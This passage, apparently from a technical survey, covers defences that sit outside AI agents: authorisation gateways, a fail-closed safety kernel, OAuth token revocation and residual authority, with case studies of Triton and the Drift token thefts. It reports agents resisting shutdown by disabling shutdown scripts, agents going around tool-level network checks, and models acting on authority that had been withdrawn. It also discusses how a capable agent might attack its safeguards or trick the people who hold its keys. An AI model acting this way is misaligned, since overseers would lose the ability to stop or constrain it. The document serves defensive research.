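Every defence that works through the text the model reads failed the tampering condition, because that text also contains the untrusted material the defence should control. All seven defences outside the model passed.

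Li and colleagues based these grades on reasoning about designs and report no attack success rates. The grades also describe a mechanism at its best. For example, a hook would not be tamper-proof in an installation where the agent can write to the hook's settings file. For the last column, Li and colleagues asked whether someone can check the policy in advance, which is easier to satisfy than Anderson's condition on size. A container relies on an operating system much larger than the one Anderson rejected.

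Li and colleagues also warn that a check outside the model covers only the actions that pass through it. In the earlier example, a file tool refused a write that the agent could still make through the shell. They found the same problem with network access. Claude Code and Gemini CLI check the destination in their own web-fetching tools, but that check doesn't apply to other programs the agent runs.

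They then gave the same model a task involving an internal server that those tools would have refused to contact. The model reached the server in five of five runs under Codex CLI, one of five under Gemini CLI and none under Claude Code. Under Claude Code it hadn't tried to reach the server, so that result isn't evidence of a working boundary. Another model, or the same model with a different prompt, might try.

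Monitors that are themselves models, like those of Claude Code and Codex CLI, are another concern because they still read text the agent wrote. Codex CLI's monitor also reads the agent's own justification for an action. Moving a monitor to another company's server would protect its code and verdicts, but it would still read the agent's text. In tests with harmless actions, Codex CLI's monitor approved all 30, and Claude Code's approved 14 of the 15 that reached it, so the monitors seldom obstruct ordinary work.

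### aiAuthZ: a gateway the agent has no credentials for

*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that decides whether an agent may carry out each tool call by checking who is asking for the call and whether that person is allowed to make it. The gateway, its rules and its records are on infrastructure for which the agent has no credentials.

1. The user writes a message. Software on the user's side attaches a code computed from the user's secret key, the user and session identifiers, a fingerprint of the message, a random number and the time. The code is an HMAC, which only somebody with the key can compute.
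2. The gateway recomputes the code. It rejects the message if the codes differ, if the time falls outside a 300-second window, or if it has seen the random number before.
3. The gateway ties the session to that user and refuses messages from anyone else in the same session.
4. When the model proposes a tool call, the agent's software sends it to the gateway with the identifier of the latest verified message.
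5. The gateway looks up the user's role and refuses any tool the rules don't list for it. It then checks details such as file paths, web addresses and recipients, and counts recent calls.
6. The gateway records the decision in a log where each entry depends on the one before, so that later edits show. It then answers "allow" or "deny".

A claim in an email to the mail assistant that the owner has approved a mass deletion has no effect on the gateway, because only a signed message carries authority. But the assistant is working for the owner when it reads the email, so any call it makes in response has the owner's permissions. Kodathala acknowledges that only the rules on the details and rate of calls then limit the damage. For a household with one user, signatures therefore add little protection, and a cap on deletions adds more. Kodathala also assumes that nobody steals the signing key,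 so the key should be kept on the owner's phone.

By default the gateway only returns a verdict, and the agent's software carries out the action. This makes the gateway tamper-proof but not always invoked. In tests with two agent programs that kept their own shell, file and web tools, the model used those tools and never called the gateway, so operators have to disable the overlapping tools. Kodathala recommends two stronger measures: a network whose only way out is the gateway, and a *credential broker*, which keeps passwords and keys on the gateway and uses them only for calls it has approved.

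Kodathala tested the system with 15 models and eight attack scenarios adapted from *Agents of Chaos*, a study in which 20 researchers spent two weeks attacking live agents. Each model faced each scenario five times, and a single dangerous tool call in any of the five runs counted as an attempt. Among the models that completed all the scenarios, refusal rates ranged from 38% to 100%. With the gateway in place, no dangerous call succeeded.

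The result shows that the outcome no longer depended on the model. It is otherwise weaker than it seems, because the rules denied those tools to the simulated user, and Kodathala concedes that it is "immediate" that such a policy blocks them. Each decision took at most 0.03 milliseconds, which presumably excludes the network trip to another machine.

A comparison on nine scenarios tests the signatures more directly. The full design blocked all nine, while a version that checked only the details of each call blocked four. In the five it missed, an attacker posed as the owner and used a tool the owner was allowed to use. Kodathala wrote the reduced version to imitate a rival design, but did not run the rival's own code.

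The gateway can also block legitimate actions. On the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a public benchmark for attacks on agents, it blocked all seven calls that would have served the attacker, but the attacks had a success rate of zero even without a defence. With the gateway, the share of ordinary tasks the two tested models completed fell from 100% to 80%, because it refused a legitimate first payment to a new recipient. The gateway relied on a list of known recipients here, and Kodathala notes that any system with the same list would have blocked the same calls.

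Kodathala, who designed the system and ran all these tests, says the gateway doesn't stop a model from being deceived, detect injected text or prevent an owner from doing something harmful but permitted. Kodathala also says that a series of individually permitted calls can still add up to harm, and that an attacker who controls the gateway defeats it. The tests didn't directly compare the gateway with a good defence inside the agent's process, so they can't show how much of the benefit comes from placing the rules outside that process and how much from having rules at all.

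### The Unfireable Safety Kernel: no kernel, no agent

If the agent's software decides whether to consult a check, the check works only when that software cooperates. Dobrin and Chmiel (2026), in *The Unfireable Safety Kernel*, find that other systems for controlling agents depend on the agent's software in this way, including a design from a Microsoft community blog in which a separate server makes the decision but the agent's software has to ask for it. In Dobrin and Chmiel's own design, a separate process called the kernel authorises every consequential action, and the operator has to set up the system so that the agent cannot take such an action without going through the kernel.

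A request passes through four checkpoints, any of which can block it: the web server, the application behind it, the place where the tool runs and the client library that contacts the kernel. The action doesn't happen if the kernel doesn't respond or its response has an invalid signature. Each approval expires and works only once. The kernel signs a log entry for each action it allows, and the operator signs the log with a key the kernel doesn't have, so outsiders can detect a compromised kernel that approves everything.

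The design also fails closed as a whole. The agent will not start if it can't reach the kernel, and it stops taking consequential actions if the connection is lost for too long. Disabling the kernel therefore disables the agent, while the kernel does not depend on the agent at all. This arrangement relies on the host that starts and stops both programs, which Dobrin and Chmiel assume is trustworthy. An equivalent rule in the mail example would prevent the assistant from running while the relay is down. The owner's mail would go unsorted during an outage, and anyone able to overload the relay could cause one.

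Dobrin and Chmiel also tried to meet Anderson's condition on verification with mathematical proofs. One proof, of a model of the design, shows that under the fail-closed setting an action can pass only if the kernel allowed it and the connection worked. Another covers a function in the actual code that decides whether the client library may contact the kernel after earlier failures. That function has only twelve possible combinations of inputs, and an ordinary test also covers them all. They tested the rest, including signatures, the log's structure and policy evaluation, but did not prove it correct.

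The kernel was first written in Python and then rewritten in Rust. Both versions gave matching results on 1,000 generated requests. A full daily comparison began after deployment, and its first run found nine differences that the earlier sampled checks had missed, including some in the kernel's decisions.

In the main evaluation, the kernel governed a self-improving system from the researchers' own company, ARYA Labs, that modifies its own components. They built a program that tried to escape by changing the protected parts of a replica of this system. Of the program's 1,000 attempted modifications, the kernel refused all 704 that targeted protected parts and allowed the 296 harmless ones. With the operator's kill switch on, it refused another 300, including 91 harmless ones. In a separate series of 6,240 authorisation requests, none bypassed the kernel.

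Dobrin and Chmiel assumed, but did not test, that the escaping program could not read the operator's signing key or change the settings of the component that stores the policy. They also did not confirm that changes the kernel allowed took effect. They say the count of zero is evidence only about the kinds of attack they tried. No outside team has tested the kernel against a live deployment. The governed system was not a language model using tools, so the numbers don't transfer directly to an assistant like the one in the mail example.

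Dobrin and Chmiel do not claim to prevent prompt injection, filter what a model writes, keep the service available during an attack, or stop an operator who misuses the signing key. They also do not claim to stop information from leaking through the pattern of approvals and refusals.

### Triton: a separate system on a reachable network

In August 2017, intruders used the Triton malware to try to reprogram the controllers of the safety shutdown system at a Saudi petrochemical refinery. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (Jeffries, Saravia et al., 2022) describes Triton as the first publicly reported malware to target a safety system of this kind. The US government later attributed the attack to a Russian research institute.

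The safety controllers were a separate system, as the process-safety standards recommend, but the refinery had not properly separated their network from the others. The intruders had been on the company's office network for at least a year before they reached the safety system. Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure* cites a report by the security firm Dragos that the safety system was connected to the operations network, against best practice. A physical key on the controller had also been left in the position that allows reprogramming.

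The separation failed against intruders who looked for a route to the safety controllers, though it would probably have been adequate against a broken sensor or a fault in the control system. A misled mail assistant that deletes too much is like the broken sensor, while an agent that treats its safeguard as an obstacle is more like the intruders. An owner who has separated the relay only well enough for the first kind of agent could easily believe that it is external to both.

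The safety controllers did shut the process down safely when an internal check of their code failed, and the investigation that followed uncovered the malware. The refinery lost production because of the shutdown. Its support staff didn't recognise the cause at first, and the company called in security specialists only after repeated failures. An owner whose relay keeps stopping might likewise keep restarting it without investigating the cause.

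Advice published after the attack focuses on how others can reach the controllers. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security told operators to remove the key and to display an alarm whenever it is in the programming position. It also told them to clean laptops used on other networks before connecting them. Jeffries and colleagues also recommend protections that are harder or impossible to attack through a computer, such as relief valves and relays. In the mail example, a physical switch that has to be pressed before the mail relay's rules can change would serve the same purpose as the key, if the owner remembers to switch it back.

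### Agents capable enough to attack the boundary

The people behind Triton had time and skill, and a capable agent might have both. An agent must be able to contact a gateway to use it, any software it can contact may contain a mistake, and better agents will find more mistakes. On this view, an external defence works only until the agent is good enough to break it.

There is some evidence that agents will try to get around their defences. Dobrin and Chmiel cite 2025 experiments by Palisade Research in which models rewrote or disabled a script meant to shut them down, sometimes despite an explicit instruction to allow the shutdown. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face during a security evaluation. The Palisade result also supports moving defences outside the system, because an agent that can edit its safeguard, as these models could, doesn't need to find a flaw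 in it.

As the objection says, no boundary is external to every possible attacker, but how much an agent gains from greater capability depends on what it can reach. Skill at finding software mistakes helps more against a large service with many functions than against a relay that accepts four kinds of request. As far as anyone knows, that skill doesn't let an agent compute a valid HMAC without the key, although the agent might find the key or trick somebody into using it. The Unfireable Safety Kernel limits what an agent can reach by fixing its routes for authorisation requests when the program is built, so an agent cannot ask the running kernel to add one.

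Testing cannot show how long a boundary will hold. Anderson observed that when a team of testers fails to break into a system, the only safe conclusion is that its security is unknown. This applies to the zeros reported by Kodathala and by Dobrin and Chmiel, and more strongly to future agents that are better than today's testers. Anderson's alternative was to prove a small mechanism correct. Dobrin and Chmiel have proved part of theirs, but a capable agent could still attack the unproved part, the host, or the people who hold the keys.

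An agent can also cause harm without attacking the boundary. It can share too much information with an approved recipient or combine permitted actions in a way nobody foresaw. Making the gateway harder to break doesn't prevent these harms. Stricter rules would help, but they also block legitimate work, such as the payment refused in the AgentDojo test.

### Training models to accept correction

These limits are a strong reason to also train models to let people stop and correct them, a property known as *corrigibility*. A corrigible model would not look for mistakes in the gateway. It might also hold back from a harmful action that the rules permit and ask its owner first.

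One theoretical account is the off-switch game, a 2017 model by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. According to Dobrin and Chmiel's summary, an agent in this model will defer to a person who wants to switch it off if it is uncertain enough about what people want. Such an agent takes the attempt to switch it off as evidence that its plan may be bad. Dobrin and Chmiel present their kernel as a complement to this model, because the kernel can halt an agent whether or not the agent's incentives favour stopping.

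Kodathala's tests suggest that the choice of model matters. Claude Fable 5 refused in all eight attack scenarios, while Claude Opus 4.8, from the same company, refused in four. Refusing an unauthorised request and accepting correction are different behaviours, but both depend on what the model has learned to do.

Training has the weakness that separation is meant to avoid, because the learned behaviour is part of the agent. The deceptive email that makes the assistant dangerous may also persuade it that the owner's order to stop is a forgery. Dobrin and Chmiel add that people can only measure how often a trained model behaves well, whereas a kernel's decision is definite. However, a definite approval shows only that the kernel allowed the action, not that the operator's policy should have allowed it.

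An invented example shows why neither layer can replace the other. Suppose that without safety training the assistant would attempt 200 harmful actions a year, of which the gateway's rules forbid 100 and permit 100. A gateway that stops 99% of the forbidden actions leaves 101 harmful ones. Training that prevents 90% of both kinds leaves 20. Together they leave about 10, if the gateway still stops 99% of the remaining forbidden attempts. That assumption may be optimistic, because a model that still attempts forbidden actions after training may have learned to wait for a good opportunity. If an email or a bad update undoes the training, the assistant attempts all 200 again, and the gateway still stops 99 of them.

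## Revoking access

A gateway checks an agent's requests one at a time and lets through any harmful ones that its rules permit. Once the owner of the mail assistant knows that something is wrong, they can withdraw its access to the mailbox altogether by having the mail service stop accepting its token. Deleting the token from the home computer would be unreliable, because a faulty harness or an intruder may have copied it.

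### Cutting the forwarder

In the 1970s, operating-system researchers studying *capabilities* worked out how to revoke access. A capability is a reference that a program cannot forge, and it both identifies a resource and gives permission to use it. One program can pass a capability to another. Redell's *Naming and Protection in Extendable Operating Systems* (1974) examined the conflict between distributing such permissions freely and revoking them later.

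Some later researchers wrote that capabilities make revocation impossible. Miller, Yee and Shapiro, in *Capability Myths Demolished*, trace this belief to a true observation: once a program holds a capability, nobody else can remove it, not even the creator of the resource. They then describe Redell's solution, which leaves the capability where it is but makes it useless. In the mail example, it would work like this:

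1. The owner has direct access to the mailbox and does not give it to the assistant.
2. The owner creates two linked objects, a forwarder and a switch, and gives the assistant a handle to the forwarder.
3. Each request goes through the forwarder and the switch to the mailbox, so the assistant can use the forwarder as if it were the mailbox.
4. To revoke access, the owner tells the switch to stop forwarding, and the switch drops its reference to the mailbox.

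After the owner revokes access, the assistant still has its handle, but its requests no longer reach the mailbox. The same is true for any program the assistant gave the handle to, because the assistant never had direct access to pass on. The owner doesn't need to know which programs those are.

The relay from the earlier example is a forwarder of this kind. If the owner deletes the mail token from the relay, the assistant can still send requests to it, but the relay cannot carry them out. This cuts off access only if the assistant has no other route to the mailbox.

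Forwarders also add steps to every request. Miller and colleagues cite a suggestion to speed requests up by storing where a chain of forwarders leads, as the operating systems KeyKOS and EROS do. But the system must delete the stored route when the owner disables the forwarder, or the program can keep using that route. Online services have the same problem when they store the results of earlier checks.

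### Access tokens and refresh tokens

Most online services give programs tokens, which are more like keys than forwarders. Anyone who has a token can copy it, and the owner cannot take back the copies. Miller and colleagues agree that access cannot be revoked in a model where permissions are only copyable keys. Online services solve this by changing which tokens they accept.

Many services issue tokens under a standard called OAuth 2.0, which lets an account owner give a program access without sharing the password. The owner approves the assistant once, and an *authorization server*, which in this example belongs to the mail company, then issues two tokens. The assistant sends the *access token* with every request to the mail servers. When that token expires, the assistant sends the *refresh token* to the authorization server and gets a new access token. If the owner revokes only the access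 token, the assistant may therefore be able to get another one.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines a standard way to revoke access tokens and refresh tokens. The program that holds a token sends it to the authorization server with the program's credentials. The server checks that it issued the token to that program and then invalidates it. Servers must support this for refresh tokens and should support it for access tokens. If a server supports revoking both kinds, revoking a refresh token should also invalidate every access token based on the same approval. Revoking an access token may also invalidate the refresh token.

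The procedure is meant for programs that no longer need their tokens, for instance because the user has uninstalled them. It is a cooperative stop because it relies on the program to send the request, which a misled assistant might never do. Lodderstedt and colleagues note that the owner can also withdraw the approval, and that the authorization server can invalidate tokens by itself, at any time. These two routes make revocation an external defence. If the owner removed the assistant from the mail company's list of connected apps, for example, the assistant's next request would fail.

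Automated revocation should handle the server's replies carefully. If the server is temporarily unavailable, it returns an error, and the program must assume that the token still works. The server also sends the same success reply for a token that was never valid, so a script that submits a mistyped token will appear to have succeeded. A safer check is to try the revoked token on a harmless request and confirm that the service refuses it.

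### How long a revoked token keeps working

The authorization server can invalidate a token immediately, but the change may not reach the mail servers immediately. The delay depends on how they check tokens.

With a *self-contained* token, the mail servers don't contact the authorization server. The token contains its permissions, its expiry time and a digital signature that the mail servers can verify themselves. This is fast, but revocation doesn't change the token, so the mail servers will accept it until it expires unless they are notified some other way.

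Other tokens only refer to a record at the authorization server, so the mail servers have to look them up. *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) defines a standard query for this. A mail server sends the token to the authorization server, which replies whether the token is active and can add details such as its permissions and expiry time. The mail server may store, or *cache*, the reply so that it doesn't have to repeat the query for every request. Richer warns that a revoked token can still work while a mail server relies on a cached reply, and says that highly sensitive systems can turn off caching.

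A third approach is for the authorization server to notify the mail servers when it revokes a token. In 2013, Lodderstedt and colleagues wrote that there was no standard for this. The OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online identity, has since published the Shared Signals Framework and the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile. These specifications let one service send another a signed message, for example that a session has been revoked, so the receiving service can end access early.

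Suppose the assistant is deleting one message a second when the owner revokes its access and the authorization server invalidates its refresh token. If the assistant has a self-contained access token with 60 minutes left, it can delete up to 3,600 more messages. If the mail servers instead check the token's status on every call and cache the result for 30 seconds, it can delete at most 30 more.

| How the mail servers check the token | Most deletions after revocation | Queries or renewals per hour | If the authorization server is unreachable |
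|---|---|---|---|
| Self-contained, lasting 60 minutes | 3,600 | 1 | The token works until it expires |
| Self-contained, lasting 5 minutes | 300 | 12 | The token works until it expires |
| Looked up, with a 30-second cache | 30 | 120 | Once the cached reply expires, the mail servers must refuse the request or accept it unchecked |
| Looked up on every call | Almost none | 3,600 | The mail servers must refuse the request or accept it unchecked |
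| Self-contained for 60 minutes, with a signal that takes 2 seconds | 2, or 3,600 if the signal is lost | 1, plus one signal per revocation | No signal arrives, and the token works until it expires |

The entry for looking up every call is "almost none" rather than "none" because a request may already be in progress when access is revoked, and the revocation may take a moment to reach all of the authorization server's machines.

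The main drawback of faster revocation is more traffic. Halving the cache time halves the number of possible deletions but doubles the number of queries. A million assistants like this one would need about 280 renewals a second with 60-minute tokens and about 33,000 queries a second with a 30-second cache. Checking every call would need a million queries a second.

Faster revocation can also make the service less reliable. With self-contained tokens, the mail servers can keep working through an outage of the authorization server. If they look up every token, the service must either fail closed or fail open during an outage. Failing closed stops every program that relies on these tokens, including harmless ones. Failing open keeps the mail running but lets revoked tokens work again, and an intruder who can overload the authorization server could cause this on purpose. Signals avoid most of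 the lookup traffic, but they fail open by default, because a mail server that receives no message keeps accepting the token. A service could combine signals with short-lived tokens, so that if a signal is lost, the revoked token works for minutes instead of an hour.

The time before revocation often matters more than the delay after it. If the owner takes two hours to notice the deletions, 7,200 messages are already gone. Replacing the 60-minute token with a 30-second cache reduces the worst total from 10,800 to 7,230, and removing the cache saves only another 30 messages. Even a short delay can allow a lot of harm if one request can delete many messages. If the mail service accepts requests to delete 1,000 messages at once, the 30 requests made before the cache expires could delete 30,000. The relay's limit of 20 deletions a day would help in all these cases, because it doesn't depend on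 anyone noticing the problem.

### The Salesloft Drift thefts of August 2025

Salesloft's Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites. Many customers had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they keep records of their own customers, so Salesloft held OAuth tokens for their Salesforce accounts. Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft* summarises the company's investigation, which found that intruders had access to its account on the code-hosting site GitHub between March and June 2025. The intruders then got into Drift's cloud environment and took customers' tokens.

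In *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Google threat intelligence researchers Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that intruders used tokens belonging to Drift, an AI chat agent, to copy Salesforce data from 8 August until at least 18 August. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's access and refresh tokens for Salesforce. The agent itself had not misbehaved, but the revocation disabled the intruders' copies of its tokens without anyone having to find them.

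The exact number of organisations that lost data is unknown. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, while Salesforce spoke of a "small number of customers".

Salesloft took part in the revocation, so the case does not fully show what outsiders can do without the company that held the tokens. Google's response a week later is a clearer example. The intruders had also stolen tokens for Drift Email, which connects to Google's mail service, and had used them on 9 August to read email in a very small number of accounts. According to Larsen and colleagues, Google revoked those tokens itself and disabled Drift's connection to Google Workspace. TechRepublic's *Salesforce Confirms New Breach Linked to Gainsight Apps* (2025) reports that Salesforce similarly revoked all active tokens for apps from another company, Gainsight, after unusual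 activity in them in November 2025.

Drift was connected to several services, so there was also no single place to cut it off. Salesforce could refuse the tokens for Salesforce, but not those for Google's mail service. Some customers had connected Drift to other applications with API keys, and Salesloft asked them to revoke these keys themselves. Similarly, if an owner removes the mail assistant's access to the mailbox, the assistant can still access a calendar at another company.

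Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company that used Drift, published a timeline of what happened to its own data:

- *12 August.* An intruder logs in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account with the stolen credential and, over the next few days, explores what it contains.
- *17 August.* The intruder exports the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes.
- *20 August.* Salesloft revokes Drift's connections to Salesforce.
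- *23 August.* Salesforce and Salesloft notify Cloudflare.
- *26 to 29 August.* Cloudflare searches the stolen text and replaces 104 of its own API tokens that it finds there.

The revocation therefore came three days after the intruder had taken the data, and Cloudflare saw no further activity after 17 August. A shorter cache time would have made no difference. To prevent or reduce the loss, somebody would have had to detect the intruder during the days of exploration, or the service would have had to limit how much Drift could export at once.

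Revocation also could not recover the stolen text, which contained other credentials. Larsen and colleagues believe the intruders were mainly looking for these, including passwords and keys for cloud services. They worked independently of the Drift tokens, so their owners had to find and revoke them separately. The 104 tokens in Cloudflare's data stayed valid for 9 to 12 days after the theft, although Cloudflare found no suspicious activity involving them. TechRadar's *Salesforce says customer data may be exposed in Gainsight incident* links the November incident to secrets stolen in August, but that account relies partly on the attackers' claims.

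Customers could look for these secrets only once they knew about the theft. Krebs on Security (2025) points out that Salesloft's notice of 20 August asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but did not say that anyone had stolen tokens. A company that revokes access should therefore also tell its customers why, even if the revocation has already ended the misuse.

### Credentials that lapse unless renewed

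In the Drift case, the tokens worked until somebody revoked them. A short-lived credential soon stops working unless somebody renews it, so access ends even if the owner never notices the problem or cannot reach the service. Zhu and Wang mention credentials that depend on a "heartbeat", a regular signal that the controller is still working, as a way to limit how long an agent keeps its access after the controller is lost.

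The protection from short-lived access tokens depends on who renews them. In the usual OAuth arrangement, the harness renews the access token automatically with its refresh token. Access then ends only if the authorization server refuses the renewal, so somebody still has to revoke it. The refresh token is in effect a long-lived key. The Drift intruders stole refresh tokens as well as access tokens, so shorter-lived access tokens might not have stopped them. Access lapses by itself only if renewal requires something that a fault in the agent's trust domain cannot supply.

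For example, a monitor at the relay could renew the assistant's credential every ten minutes as long as it detects nothing unusual. If the monitor crashes or loses its connection, an assistant deleting one message a second can delete at most 600 more before its credential expires. With a long-lived key, it could continue until the owner noticed and revoked the key.

This arrangement doesn't help if the monitor works but the owner cannot reach it. If the owner is on a flight and the monitor doesn't flag the deletions, it will keep renewing the credential until the flight ends. The owner could also require a confirmation from their phone every morning. Access would then end within a day of the last confirmation, but mail would go unsorted whenever they forgot to confirm. The owner might also start tapping "yes" out of habit without looking, and the confirmation would then do little except show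 that they can still be reached.

If the authorization server fails, agents with short-lived credentials soon stop working, so a credential's lifetime is a compromise. OpenAI's December 2024 outage took more than four hours to repair after the diagnosis. If an authorization server failed for that long, agents with ten-minute credentials would stop within ten minutes, while those with six hours left would keep working. But in six hours the assistant could also delete 21,600 messages after its owner revokes its access, if the mail servers don't check for revocation. Ten minutes is probably better for an agent that can delete mail, because leaving mail unsorted during an outage does little harm. An agent that keeps a hospital's stock records up to date might need longer.

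Replacing long-lived keys on a schedule gives weaker protection of the same kind. After the theft, Cloudflare began changing the secrets for its connected services every week. The intruder took about four and a half days from the first login to the final export. If Salesloft's token for Cloudflare had changed weekly, a change would have had about a two in three chance of falling within that period. The intruder would then have had to steal the new token.

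The mail servers must also enforce expiry by checking the expiry time against their own clock, so that an intruder on the home computer cannot extend it.

### Separate credentials for each agent

The mail service can block the assistant alone only if it can distinguish the assistant's requests from the owner's. If the assistant logs in with the owner's password, its requests may look the same as those from the owner's phone. The owner then has to change the password to cut off the assistant, which probably also disconnects the phone and every other program that uses that password. The owner might hesitate because of this, while the assistant deletes another 60 messages a minute. If the assistant has its own token, the owner can revoke that token and keep reading mail on the phone.

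Companies have had similar problems with older kinds of automation. Kevin Bocek, an executive at CyberArk, which sells identity security, writes in SC Media's *An identity security crisis looms in the age of agentic AI* that almost all office-automation bots share credentials or use an employee's, and that groups of bots often use the same employee's login. This makes it almost impossible to tell which bot did something or to contain a breach. He recommends giving each AI agent a unique identity, so that a company can disconnect one that misbehaves. Bocek has a commercial interest in this conclusion, and he doesn't measure how common the problem is, though his argument doesn't depend on that.

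Miller and colleagues give a technical reason why programs share credentials. Many systems keep a list of who may use each resource. A list with an entry for every running program is hard to maintain, so in practice the entries are for user accounts, and every program a user starts has that user's access. In capability systems, each running program has its own permissions. Two copies of the mail assistant could therefore have different permissions, and the owner could cut off one without affecting the other.

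Separate credentials make narrow revocation possible, but the owner also needs to know which credentials are affected. After the Drift thefts, Google could revoke the tokens for Drift Email without affected users losing their mail accounts, because the tokens belonged to that app. Other responses were broader. Martin reports in *Salesforce Re-Enables Salesloft Integrations (Except Drift) Following Hacks* that Salesforce disabled all of Salesloft's integrations on 28 August and later restored all except Drift. Cloudflare disconnected every outside service from its Salesforce account and then reconnected them one at a time with new secrets, a reasonable precaution while nobody knew how far the intruders had got.

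Revoking an agent's own credential still leaves it with access if it can also use its owner's, for example through a logged-in browser on the home computer. To prevent this, the owner would have to keep that login off the computer or run the agent where it cannot reach the browser. Programs to which the agent has already passed access may keep it, and jobs it has already queued may still run.

Separate credentials take more work to manage. A household with three agents that each use four services would need 12 credentials, or four if the agents shared them. To cut off one agent, the owner would have to revoke all four of its credentials, and missing one would leave the agent with access to that service. A company with thousands of agents would need software to issue and track the credentials. That software should run outside the agents' trust domains, because an agent that can issue itself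 a new credential can undo its own revocation.

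## What can continue after access is revoked

A revoked token no longer works, but the agent may already have used it to start something that can finish without it. Suppose the mail assistant asked the mail company yesterday to send a message next Monday. If the company checks the token only when it accepts a request, it will send the message on Monday even if the owner revokes the token today.

### Residual authority and its carriers

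*Residual authority* is the power to cause further effects that remains after a revocation or termination. Zhu and Wang call the objects that hold this authority carriers, and each kind of carrier needs a different measure to close it.

| Carrier | Example | What would close it |
|---|---|---|
| Derived credential | A password that the assistant created so another program could read the mail | The mail company also revokes whatever the assistant created with its token |
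| Delegated subtask | A search for hotels that the assistant handed to a travel company's agent | The travel company ends the subtask and anything it has started in turn |
| Queued message | A booking request waiting in the travel company's queue | The program that reads the queue checks whether the authority is still current |
| Timer | The message scheduled for Monday | The mail company cancels it, or checks the authority again on Monday |
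| Reservation | A hotel room on hold until midnight | The hotel refuses to turn the hold into a booking |
| Accepted operation | A request to delete 1,000 messages that the mail company is already carrying out | Perhaps nothing, though the company may be able to stop before it reaches the last message |

People who press "remove access" probably expect all of the agent's activity to stop. *Delegation Rights* (2026), which discusses AI agents that act in their users' accounts, argues that revocation should stop pending automated work as well as invalidate the agent's credentials.

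Existing software can fall short of this even when it works as documented. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Does Authorization End?*, tested Kafka, a system that passes records between programs through servers called brokers. After a program's write permission was deleted and every broker had applied the change, a request that had already passed the permission check could still add its record. NATS, another messaging system, can report that it has no stored or pending messages even though programs can still publish results from work it has already handed out.

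Santos-Grueiro distinguishes three things that people might mean when they say that an authorisation has ended:

- Nobody can use it to start anything new.
- Work already started under it can no longer cause an effect that the owner would reject.
- All work started under it has stopped.

In the Kafka test, nobody could start new work, but earlier work could still cause an unwanted effect. An owner needs to rule out both new work and unwanted effects from earlier work. Stopping all work is stricter and often unnecessary, because some unfinished work can only end in a way the owner accepts.

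For Kafka, Santos-Grueiro built a gate that blocks new use of the revoked permission and confirms the revocation only after earlier requests have finished. In a test installation, it worked for one type of write and didn't delay unrelated requests. The confirmation takes longer, but the owner can then rely on it. Santos-Grueiro chose the cases for their variety, so they don't show how common such gaps are.

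### A late booking after three successful stops

Zhu and Wang describe a case in which every sign suggests that an agent has stopped, yet it still causes a new effect. With the details of the mail example filled in, it could go like this:

1. The assistant asks a travel company to hold a hotel room. It also puts a message in the company's queue that tells a booking program to confirm the room at midnight.
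2. The owner cancels the task, and the harness acknowledges the cancellation.
3. The owner revokes the assistant's token.
4. The harness exits, and the owner can see that it is no longer running.
5. At midnight, the booking program reads the message and turns the hold into a paid booking.

Each of the three stops worked. The harness acknowledged receiving the request, the revocation disabled the token, and one process on the home computer ended. But the queue had already accepted the message, and the booking program can act on it without the token or the harness.

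### Why deleting everything downstream is also wrong

The owner could ask the travel company to shut down everything the assistant had started, including the booking program. But if the owner's partner uses the same program under a separate authorisation, the partner would lose bookings unrelated to the assistant. Leaving the program running isn't safe either, because it could keep acting on the owner's withdrawn authority while appearing to act on the partner's.

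Whether work can continue after access is revoked depends on where the authority for it came from. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and Lee, 2026) gives the example of an agent that schedules a data export before its organisation revokes a grant to the agent's manager. The system must refuse the export if it depended entirely on that grant, but may allow it if an independent grant also supports it. Before the revocation, these two cases can have identical records in a system that tracks only who can currently access what. The system therefore has to keep some record of how each permission arose.

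For each piece of work, Zhu and Wang record every set of authorisations that is just enough to permit it, and which of these sets it uses. If the owner and the partner may each book a room alone, the sets are {owner} and {partner}. If a booking needs both, the only set is {owner, partner}, so withdrawing the owner's authority leaves no set that permits it.

A booking that currently relies on {owner} can continue under {partner} only if the system makes a new authorisation decision; it isn't enough that the partner could have authorised the room. The new set must be one of the recorded sets, exclude the withdrawn authority and contain only authorisations that are still valid. The system switches to the new set in one step, and the work may not change or grow in the process.

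### The protocol of Zhu and Wang

Their protocol closes off everything that still depends on one withdrawn authorisation, in four steps:

1. *Retire the old authority.* A central ledger gives each authorisation a version number. It marks the current version as retired, and from then on nobody can use that version to issue or extend permissions. The ledger also fixes the list of services to check and the list of messages already on their way between them.
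2. *Place a fence at each service.* The service puts the fence and all incoming requests in a single order. It refuses any request under the retired version that comes after the fence. For each request that it accepted earlier, it issues a signed receipt, and no further effect may follow from that request.
3. *Account for every handoff.* Each message between services has a unique identifier. The sender records that it sent the message, and there must be exactly one recorded outcome: the receiver accepted it, a fence refused it, or it expired.
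4. *Return a verdict.* A separate verifier combines the evidence from all the services.

The ledger alone would not prevent the hotel booking, because the queue accepted the message before the retirement. The travel company can prevent it by installing the fence before midnight. If the booking program confirms the room after the retirement but before the fence is installed, the booking stands and the receipt records it.

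A fence requires the service to check an agent's authority at the moment an effect becomes final. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) compares this kind of fence to the "fencing tokens" of older distributed systems. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tests such a check, which added at most 0.63 milliseconds to a typical request in serial tests. In the same work, when permissions changed without notice, all five models tested mostly completed their tasks through effects they no longer had authority for, which is why the check shouldn't be left to the agent.

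The handoff records account for messages in transit, which the fences miss. A mail company and a travel company could both truthfully report no unfinished work while a message is travelling between them. The protocol compares identifiers rather than only counting messages, because a lost message and a duplicated one would cancel out in a total.

There are three possible verdicts:

- *Quiescent:* the evidence is complete, and the retired authority cannot cause a new effect at any listed service.
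- *Not quiescent:* there is a known piece of work or a message that could still cause one, or a service accepted a request that its fence should have refused.
- *Indeterminate:* evidence is missing, out of date or contradictory, and nobody has found a specific open item.

A timeout never changes either of the other verdicts to quiescent. A quiescent verdict applies to only one authorisation, so the booking program can keep working for the partner.

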